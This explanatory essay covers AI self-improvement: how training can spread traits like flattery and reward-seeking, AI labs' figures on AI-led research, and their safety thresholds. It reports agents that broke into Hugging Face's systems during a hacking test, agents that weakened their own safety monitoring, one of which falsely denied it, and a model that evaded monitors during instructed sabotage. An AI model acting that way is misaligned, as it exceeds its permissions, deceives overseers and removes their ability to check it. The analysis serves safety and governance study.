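The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes each of them 10% more likely because flattering answers happen to be correct more often. The share of flattering answers then rises to 22%, although the reward depended only on correctness.

In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues kept the rewards the same and varied only how the trait correlated with answer quality. The trait spread when it accompanied good answers, declined when it accompanied bad ones and stayed the same when no answer had it. They then trained a very small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, rewarding only correct answers. The equation closely matched how much wrong suggestions swayed the model during training.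 Something similar may explain the losses in Absolute Zero. A refusal never solves a puzzle, so training could weaken any habit connected with refusing.

The equation describes one step and doesn't predict which traits will prevail over many steps. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that making training more varied without changing the amount of computing favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

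A simple calculation makes the prediction plausible. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts. With ten kinds of task, the model gets 10,000 attempts at each, enough to learn the tricks that each requires. With 10,000 kinds, it gets ten attempts at each and has little chance to learn those tricks. But the habit of guessing what the grader will reward could be useful in all 100,000 attempts, so the model practices it as much as before.

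*Physics of RL*, an earlier post on the same idea, explores it in a mathematical toy model where training continues until learning levels off, however much computing that takes. In the model, enough variety in the training tasks makes reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at first. This requires that thinking about reward improves performance on average, and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as task-specific skills do. The model also assumes that learning to do a task directly doesn't help an agent do it by thinking about reward. As its author says, nobody should rely on the model's details. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and isn't reward-seeking. Variety may therefore favour general competence too, and the model doesn't show which would grow faster.

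When an AI sets its own tasks, its incentives depend heavily on the grader. Absolute Zero generates varied puzzles, but Python checks every answer, so the surest way to score well is to be right. When another model does the grading, as in SIMA 2, a system has more to gain from learning what that model tends to reward. An AI free to choose its goals in any subject might give itself the most varied training of all, often with only another model to grade it. However, the drift towards familiar tasks that occurs without a reliable check would reduce that variety, and with it the incentive to learn what the grader rewards.

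Selection can also spread good traits. OpenAI added a small fraction of tasks that rewarded traits such as honesty to a model's usual training mixture, and compared it with models that had received the same amount of training without those tasks. The added tasks improved the model's behaviour well beyond the situations they covered. A developer could require a self-improving system to include a fixed share of such tasks in every round, while letting it choose the rest. It is unclear whether the benefit would survive many rounds, and a system that had learned to watch its grader might learn to score well on those tasks without acquiring the traits they reward.

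### Comparing goals by their effect on safety

None of these experiments varies only how much of the goal people specify and then measures safety. Qu and colleagues changed the instructions but measured ability, while the systems that Shao and colleagues tested for safety also differed in their models and tasks. The experiments therefore don't show whether an agent told to "get better" loses more of its safeguards than one told to raise a particular score.

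Researchers could take an agent with ordinary safety training, give copies of it the three kinds of instruction that Qu and colleagues used, and allow each copy the same computing budget. After every round, they would test whether the agent still refused harmful requests, kept its promises and avoided tampering with its evaluator. Another group of copies should get the same amount of training on tasks written by people, to separate the effect of self-improvement from the effect of further training. The agents should have no access to the safety tests, because some may otherwise learn to pass them without becoming safer.

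Each instruction would need many runs, since Zhong's models started out alike and ended up very different. The agent should also be much stronger than Zhong's 2-billion-parameter model or the 7-billion-parameter models that produced several of Shao and colleagues' results. Qu and colleagues' open run suggests that a weak agent told to improve may change too little about itself to reveal the problem.

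## What AI companies report from inside their own research

The leading AI companies already use their best models to help build the next ones, and in 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all published figures on how much they do this. These models are far stronger than those in most published experiments on self-improvement, and they work on the companies' real systems. But most of the figures measure how well a model reaches a goal someone has given it, and only a few concern the choice of goal.

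### Reaching a goal that people have set

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic says a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

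The size of the gain depends on how wasteful the starting code was, so this result doesn't mean that real training runs go 52 times faster. Comparing models is more useful, since each had the same code and the same checks. In under a year, Claude went from slightly below a skilled person's result to far above it. Recursive gave its research system the same kind of task, in which people choose a metric and the AI looks for ways to improve it.

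Claude had more freedom in the project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, in which the agents designed the experiments themselves and shared their findings. Anthropic scored the results on a scale with a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does when trained on correct answers:

share of gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

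Suppose the floor is 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 80%. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, which would be a score of 64.6%. The agents recovered 97%, which would be 79.4%.

The difference was partly due to effort, since the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working a normal week would put in about 80. Still, the agents used only about $18,000 of computing, so a company could easily afford to repeat this many times. A more serious problem is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Some of the agents' ideas may work only in that set-up, so the 97% probably overstates what they learned about supervision in general.

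Anthropic says the only meaningful role people played was setting the direction, but they had also defined success through their scoring rubric.

The company also sorts its employees' coding sessions by difficulty. In the hardest group, the problem has no clear specification and the engineer isn't sure what an answer would look like. Claude succeeded at 76% of these in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while a person would normally have needed two or three days.

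Anthropic calls such tasks open-ended, but they differ from open-ended self-improvement. The engineer had already decided that the crashes should stop, and left only the diagnosis and the method to Claude.

Another copy of Claude judged whether each session succeeded, which is an obvious weakness. If this judge never fails a good session and wrongly passes a constant share of failed ones, that share can't be higher than 26%, or the earlier score would have been higher. Even at 26%, the true success rate in May would be about 68%, so constant leniency can't explain the rise. Growing leniency could explain more of it, for example if newer models write more convincing accounts of faulty work. The mix of tasks that engineers hand over may also have changed.

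### Choosing the next step

One of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring how well a model chooses a goal. The company took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher used Claude to investigate a question, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In 129 of them, it found a moment when the researcher set off in an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

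Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a standard error of a little over four percentage points. The 13-point rise is about two standard errors of the difference if the errors are independent, and perhaps more reliable than that because both models faced the same moments.

However, Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly. To check the judge, it also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. This is reassuring, since a judge that simply preferred Claude's ideas would have preferred them in both sets.

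This pair of results matters more to the question of self-chosen goals than the 52-fold speed-up does. A company that lets an AI choose the direction can't restrict the AI to the moments when people would have chosen badly, because nobody knows at the time which moments those are. Let q be the share of moments at which the researcher's choice is weak, and suppose that all the others are strong. The model then has the better idea in a share of cases equal to

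0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

which exceeds one half only when q is above about 68%. If researchers choose badly a third of the time, the model has the better idea in about 35% of cases. On these figures, Claude would make a useful adviser to a researcher who is stuck, but a poor replacement for one who isn't.

The calculation is rough because many real choices are neither weak nor strong. The 20% figure also covers several models, so the best one may do better. Suggestions that only matched a strong move may not have counted as better, so 20% could understate how sensible the suggestions were. The test measures how often an idea is better but not by how much, though one very good idea can make up for several mediocre ones. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to guess their results while already knowing the results of the researcher's choice.

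Every session also began with a problem that a researcher had chosen. Choosing what to investigate is a much bigger decision than choosing the next experiment, and Anthropic reports no comparable test of that decision. It does say that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about goals, in both engineering and research.

Anthropic considers the objection that this remaining human work matters most. It replies that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does very well. It adds that research judgement may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires. The first part of this reply is plausible, but it weakens the case for letting an AI choose its own goals. If most progress comes from execution, a company can get most of the speedup while people still choose the direction.

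### How much of the work AI leads

By September 2026 Anthropic had a broader measure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) put the verb in quotation marks, and some caution seems right, because Claude worked under human supervision and an employee can lead a project that a manager chose. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise is probably too large to be an artefact of those ratings, but it doesn't show that Claude chose the topics of a quarter of the company's research.

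OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person worked. Until June, agents had worked fewer total hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used over $7,000. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

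These agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving them out is reasonable for measuring coding, but it removes the kind of work where it is hardest to tell whether an agent chose well.

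OpenAI sorted the agents' output by the stages of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning was still a minimal part of the output. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces, and a plan takes far fewer tokens than the code that carries it out, so this measure may understate the importance of the agents' planning. OpenAI's description of who makes the decisions is better evidence. According to that description, people set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and determine whether to scale up, pause or release a system. At least formally, then, these decisions remain with people.

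In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly found that AI was automating some components of AI research but that people remained involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) gives the figures behind this finding. AI made 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but only 11.9% of changes counted as fully autonomous. In the other 88.1%, people set the direction, corrected the AI repeatedly or rewrote important parts.

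A change counted as autonomous if it needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. This measures how much steering an agent needs, not who chose the goal. If an engineer chooses a goal and describes it precisely in one request, the resulting change still counts as autonomous. If the 11.9% rises to 50% next year, that could mean only that agents understand requests better.

Google may have gone further in handing over another kind of decision, how to allocate computing. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents control part of the computing resources used to develop the next Gemini models. This allocation partly determines which ideas get tried, and under OpenAI's scheme it is one of the decisions about what to work on. An agent has little influence over the direction of research if it only moves spare chips between approved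 experiments, but a lot if it can deprive an experiment of computing. It would be useful to know which of these Google's agents can do.

### Whether the research goes faster

Progress should speed up when AI does so much of the work, but the speedup is hard to measure. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

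A discussion under a post by Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, gives one reason. If researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and need the two in fixed proportions, they could produce at most twice as much code before the other work held them back, even if code became instant and free. An eightfold rise suggests that either the proportions have changed or much of the new code is work that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic describes work of the second kind, in which Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were valuable, but they did not bring a better model four years closer.

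Researchers' own estimates are not much more reliable. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier survey, which Anthropic had used in a risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and its framing, and because people find such effects hard to estimate.

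The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR measured how quickly the models' ability on well-specified tasks was rising and compared this with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's best estimate was about twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

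Much of this rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has exactly doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's help. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing for training did not explain the result.

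METR took no payment and had far more access than outsiders usually get, so this is better evidence than a company's own figures. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which it said could help competitors, so other researchers can't check the estimate properly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives some reason to want a check. It compares Anthropic's public statement in August, that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, with the private version of the same report. The private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate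 was to two and how unsure the company was about it.

The acceleration also occurred while people were still choosing the goals, and METR measured it on tasks with clear answers. This is evidence that AI can speed up research considerably without choosing its own aims. These figures don't show whether choosing its own aims would speed up research further.

Google's record is harder to interpret because the company has described it in different ways. According to Fortune (2026), Google was citing its rapid releases of small Flash models in September 2026 as a sign that it led in recursive self-improvement. Its larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was then months late. The October report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the quality of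 the Gemini 4 models and the speed of their release. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the self-improvement loop runs by itself and said people would keep overseeing it.

These statements may all be true. AI could help design models, tune their settings, generate data and find bugs, and so deserve credit for a better model, even if the whole process from idea to release takes about as long as before. Kavukcuoglu also seems to use "recursive self-improvement" in the loose sense. But a company has a reason to play down acceleration in a safety report and to play it up in an interview with a financial newspaper. The October finding deserves more weight, because Google had to support it with an assessment. The position may also have changed in the weeks between, since Google released four Gemini 4 models from 13 October to 18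 November.

### Agents that went beyond their tasks

The companies have also reported cases in which an agent with an assigned task did something nobody wanted. The best-known case occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could attack computer systems. A group of agents broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI programmers, reports that OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR each published an investigation.

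Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents by mid-October, most from May or June. Later that month OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. ABC News reports in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence at a task but had no satisfying explanation.

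In the Hugging Face case, people had set the task, but the agents still went outside the test. A task describes the result someone wants and usually says little about what an agent must leave alone while pursuing it. A hacking evaluation is an extreme example because it asks for behaviour that would be a crime elsewhere, so its safety depends on how well the agents are contained. The monitoring cases are more worrying in this respect because the instructions were ordinary. The agents assumed a permission that nobody had given them, without choosing a new goal. An agent with a fixed goal can do this as easily as one that picks its own.

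If Omohundro is right that a capable system will treat a barrier as a problem to solve, behaviour like this is to be expected. But an agent could also weaken a monitor because it misread an instruction, and that would need a different remedy from a wish to avoid being watched. The false denial makes a misreading somewhat less likely, though models also give wrong accounts of their own actions for no evident purpose.

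It is also hard to know how common such behaviour is. Nineteen cases would be a very small share of the work done by agents that put in more hours than OpenAI's researchers. But the published list includes only cases the company noticed and chose to disclose, and an agent that weakens monitoring makes the next case harder to notice. The incidents can't show that a set task makes no difference, because there is no comparison group of agents left to choose their own goals.

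A set task probably does help people recognise when something has gone wrong. When an agent on a test reaches another company's servers, everyone can agree that it has exceeded its instructions. If the agent were told only to get better, and it took extra computing power or copied data from another team, an investigator would first have to work out whether this was part of the job. People could solve much of this problem by listing forbidden actions separately from the goal, but they would have to think of them in advance.

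OpenAI responded by restricting what agents could reach. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. Some other research continued under stronger controls. The company says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely and can't assume safety work will keep pace with its models' abilities.

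In August, after early evidence that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking, OpenAI also required researchers to run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Some of that increase was probably useful work that could safely be done on weaker models. Still, a limit on one model can leave the total amount of training almost unchanged, so a company restricting a self-improvement loop would also need to watch where the freed computing power goes.

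## Company rules and thresholds for automated AI research

OpenAI restricted Astra under a written policy that requires safeguards for models with that level of hacking ability, even when only OpenAI staff use them. Anthropic and Google have similar policies, and all three policies include at least one capability threshold for automated AI research. Each company sets its own thresholds, judges for itself whether a model has reached them, and can change them.

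### Replacing Anthropic's researchers or doubling the pace

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has one threshold for automated research, which the company's models could reach in two ways. They could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research.

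"Dramatically" here means at least doubling. AI's overall capabilities must be rising at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and at least twice as fast as the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress. The doubling doesn't have to have happened yet if Anthropic expects it.

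In the company's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing and make their methods three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as using nine times as much computing. Doubling the pace fits two such years of progress into one, which has the same effect as using 9 × 9 = 81 times as much computing.

This standard is more demanding than it sounds. If computing still grows only threefold, better methods must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three normal years of improvement (3 × 3 × 3) in one. AI would have to triple the pace of improvement in methods to double the pace of progress overall. Researchers' productivity might have to more than triple because, as Anthropic points out, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its output.

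Anthropic lists two sets of measures for a model that crosses the threshold. One set covers its own plans, which include alignment tests and ambitious security projects. Anthropic would also keep complete logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or other AI systems. It would publish the findings and have at least one outside expert review them.

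Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go much further. A developer should make a strong argument that nobody, even with a government's backing, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models cause a catastrophe on their own. Anthropic warns that by this stage AI may have done much of the research behind the argument, so developers should consider whether the AI manipulated the evidence. But the company writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

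### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels for self-improvement. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI (May 2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

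OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can fully automate AI research, which either of two signs would show. The first is an agent that does a research scientist's job at a superhuman level. The second is producing a new generation of model, comparable to the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). That pace must last for several months. At four weeks a generation, about three new generations would be possible during a three-month wait to see whether the pace lasts.

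OpenAI's criterion of a superhuman agent is meant to give earlier warning. But the essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI never explains how it would distinguish such an agent from today's models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks.

OpenAI requires stronger security for a model rated High, mainly to prevent theft. It also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use of a model rated High at hacking, but it doesn't list that requirement under self-improvement. The omission is odd because a model that speeds up research does so mostly through internal use. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

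### Google's link between research ability and misalignment

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) also sets two levels for research ability. A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. It is unclear from the wording whether the model must be able to replace just one team or every team.

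Google recommends one security level for AI that accelerates AI research and a higher one for AI that automates it, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Level 3, for acceleration, may include controls that stop any one person from accessing the model's weights alone. Level 4, for automation, adds measures such as isolating the weights. Google stresses that the whole field would have to adopt Level 4.

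Google's framework treats research ability and misalignment as one area of risk. A third level, below the two for research ability, covers models that can work out details of their situation and get round basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. When a model reaches this level, Google reassesses the risk periodically and may add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning during high-risk work. Combining these concerns makes sense because a model that does AI research has unusually good opportunities to influence its successors.

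The framework has a gap for self-improvement, though. Google must judge the remaining risk of severe harm acceptable before it releases a model that has reached one of the research levels or uses it for high-risk work inside the company, but not before it develops the model further. The line between use and development is clear for a chatbot but not for a model that writes its successor's training data, because using the model is then part of developing the next one. Whether Google must judge the risk before such work depends on whether it counts the work as a high-risk internal use.

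### Comparing the thresholds

| Threshold | What the company measures | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: automated research | Ability to replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or progress at twice the earlier pace | Security projects, full logs, alignment tests and published risk reports; delay only under certain conditions | The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy |
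| OpenAI: High | Effect equal to a mid-career engineer for every researcher | Stronger security | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees them |
| OpenAI: Critical | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As for High |
| Google: acceleration | Progress substantially faster than in the past | Security Level 3; a safety case before release or high-risk internal use | An internal governance body that the framework does not name |
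| Google: automation | Ability to replace any team that improves AI, at similar cost | Security Level 4, if the whole field adopts it; the same safety case | As for acceleration |

If automation tripled the pace of progress at all three companies and the trend was still rising, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold and Google would probably have reached its acceleration level. OpenAI would still be well short of the fivefold speed in its definition of Critical. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the cost would cross Anthropic's threshold but not Google's automation level.

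### The origin of the goal

None of these thresholds depends on who chose what the AI should improve. The small agent that Qu and colleagues told only to get better would be far below all of them. A frontier model would cross Anthropic's threshold if it doubled the pace of progress, even if it did so only by raising scores that people had picked.

Anthropic's policy requires its risk reports to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This rule depends on how the company uses a model as well as what the model can do, but people can still set the goal of fully autonomous research. OpenAI studies "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, but has not set separate thresholds for it.

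The tests have the same limitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five sets of tests for self-improvement, and nearly all the tasks have a fixed target. In one task, the agent gets a single chip and must train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. Its score is the share of the original training time that it saves. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or about 3.6 times the original speed. In another, the agent has five hours to improve an existing model on a named benchmark, and scores zero if a judge finds that it trained on the test material.

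Only six tasks give the agent much freedom to decide what matters. In these, it must find misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments from real OpenAI experiments without being told what to look for, though people already know the right answers.

Companies could reasonably set their thresholds without considering who chose the AI's goal. Most of the hazards of self-improvement remain when people set the task. A very capable system can be dangerous with any goal, and a weak one can do little damage even if it picks its own.

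An AI that chooses its own direction might become much better at something its developer isn't testing, such as manipulating people. Google has a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, so its tests might catch this. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and handles it through other rules. A company could reduce this risk by recording who chose each goal and testing more widely when the AI chose it, which would take much less work than lowering every threshold.

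Anthropic's reporting schedule is another problem, because it wasn't designed for a system that changes several times a day. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, and must publish an extra analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. A self-improvement loop that produces a new version every three hours could produce 240 in those 30 days, though most would probably differ little from the one before.

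### Anthropic's judgements that it was below the threshold

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed that argument and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support it. The staff survey had weaknesses, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

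METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field. The tests are stronger evidence, since a company that had automated its own research might not announce it. METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, offer them more detailed answer choices, and report metrics that would give earlier warning.

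Anthropic (2026) wrote on 10 February that Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although the threshold did not yet require one.

By the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was less confident but still placed its models below the revised threshold. Brinsa's comparison of the two versions showed that the company privately estimated the acceleration at just under double. That is hard to reconcile with a rule under which expecting a doubling is enough to cross the threshold. But the rule doesn't specify how soon the doubling must be likely, so Anthropic could be close to the threshold, think the pace would probably keep rising, and still report that it had not crossed it.

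Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must get a full outside review of any risk report if it has removed important information from the public version. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they see everything it can legally share. Below the threshold, such a review is usually optional, but the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board can demand one.

### OpenAI's ratings

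In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored below the level that OpenAI uses as a sign of High ability in self-improvement. The test used 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 bugs.

With so few bugs, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, and solving one more bug would have raised the score by 2.4 points. Luck could easily decide which side of the threshold a model falls on. OpenAI doesn't have to follow the score, because its framework also allows an overall judgement of the evidence. This guards against a noisy test but makes the rating harder for outsiders to predict or check.

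Two months later, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, while the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol remained below that level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of Astra as the first model with this rating that it was "deploying externally", so an unreleased model could have reached the level earlier. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for admitting the rating and adding monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts that these would be enough if they were really needed.

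No outside group checked OpenAI's self-improvement rating for the earlier GPT-5.5, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, although outside evaluators had tested the model for biological and hacking risks. The essay recommends that independent bodies decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the companies have a commercial interest in continuing. METR's later work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can assess automated research if the company gives them access to internal data.

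### What happened when a model became Critical

OpenAI has not announced a Critical rating for self-improvement, but it has given one for hacking. Its framework requires a halt at that rating in both categories, so the hacking case is the best available evidence of what "halt" means in practice.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some outside experts thought OpenAI's models might already be Critical, though the company was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if such an attack did not meet the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. A model is Critical at hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help,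 or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. One break-in could hardly show the first ability, and whether it showed the second depends on how new the attack was and how well protected the target was.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before the release, described how the company was preparing for such a model. Before launching Astra, OpenAI encrypted saved versions of it, restricted access to them, and set up monitoring that alerts people who can stop a job. It also required new versions to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, and paused any work with Astra that did not meet the new rules. Its leaders then judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

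To end the halt, OpenAI had to meet new conditions, but it wrote those conditions itself and decided when it had met them. The safeguards were substantial, and the pauses had real downsides. But OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model became Critical, and the April 2025 version still appears to be in force. If a model becomes Critical for self-improvement, the halt could last months or only a few days.

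The safeguards also depend partly on monitoring, which is becoming less reliable. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When researchers told Astra to perform certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

### Thresholds that change as models approach them

Critics of company policies worry that developers will move a threshold when a model gets close to it, and Anthropic's record gives this worry some support. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently into a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards. At the same time, it added a threshold for automated AI research.

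In March 2025, Anthropic split the research threshold into one for AI that could fully automate entry-level research and another for AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. Its warning of 10 February 2026 concerned the entry-level threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy, and the current version has no entry-level threshold.

Anthropic later made two changes to what it counts as a doubled pace. In April 2026, it explained that it meant doubling the growth in AI's capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July, it excluded cases in which progress stays steady or slows but would be much slower without AI. For example, new ideas might become so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at the old pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold.

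Anthropic's reason for the July change is sensible. It wants to detect the start of runaway recursive self-improvement, and progress may continue at the same pace if other factors keep offsetting AI's contribution. But a company in that position would already depend heavily on AI for its research, and progress could speed up quickly if those factors weakened.

Both changes favoured the reading that is harder to satisfy, and they came in the months when Anthropic was approaching a doubled pace. The company published each change with a reason and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", so the changes don't show bad faith. The current policy also has a separate threshold for AI with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, which a model could reach long before it could replace all researchers. Still, a threshold gives less protection if the company can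 decide every doubtful case as it comes up. It would help if someone outside the company approved changes, but at present Anthropic's board approves them after consulting the trust.

### The dropped commitment to pause

The February rewrite also removed a much stronger promise from the policy. Earlier versions committed Anthropic not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did.

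Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective-action problem, in which no company acting alone can produce the result they would all prefer. The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful developer pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest safeguards set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

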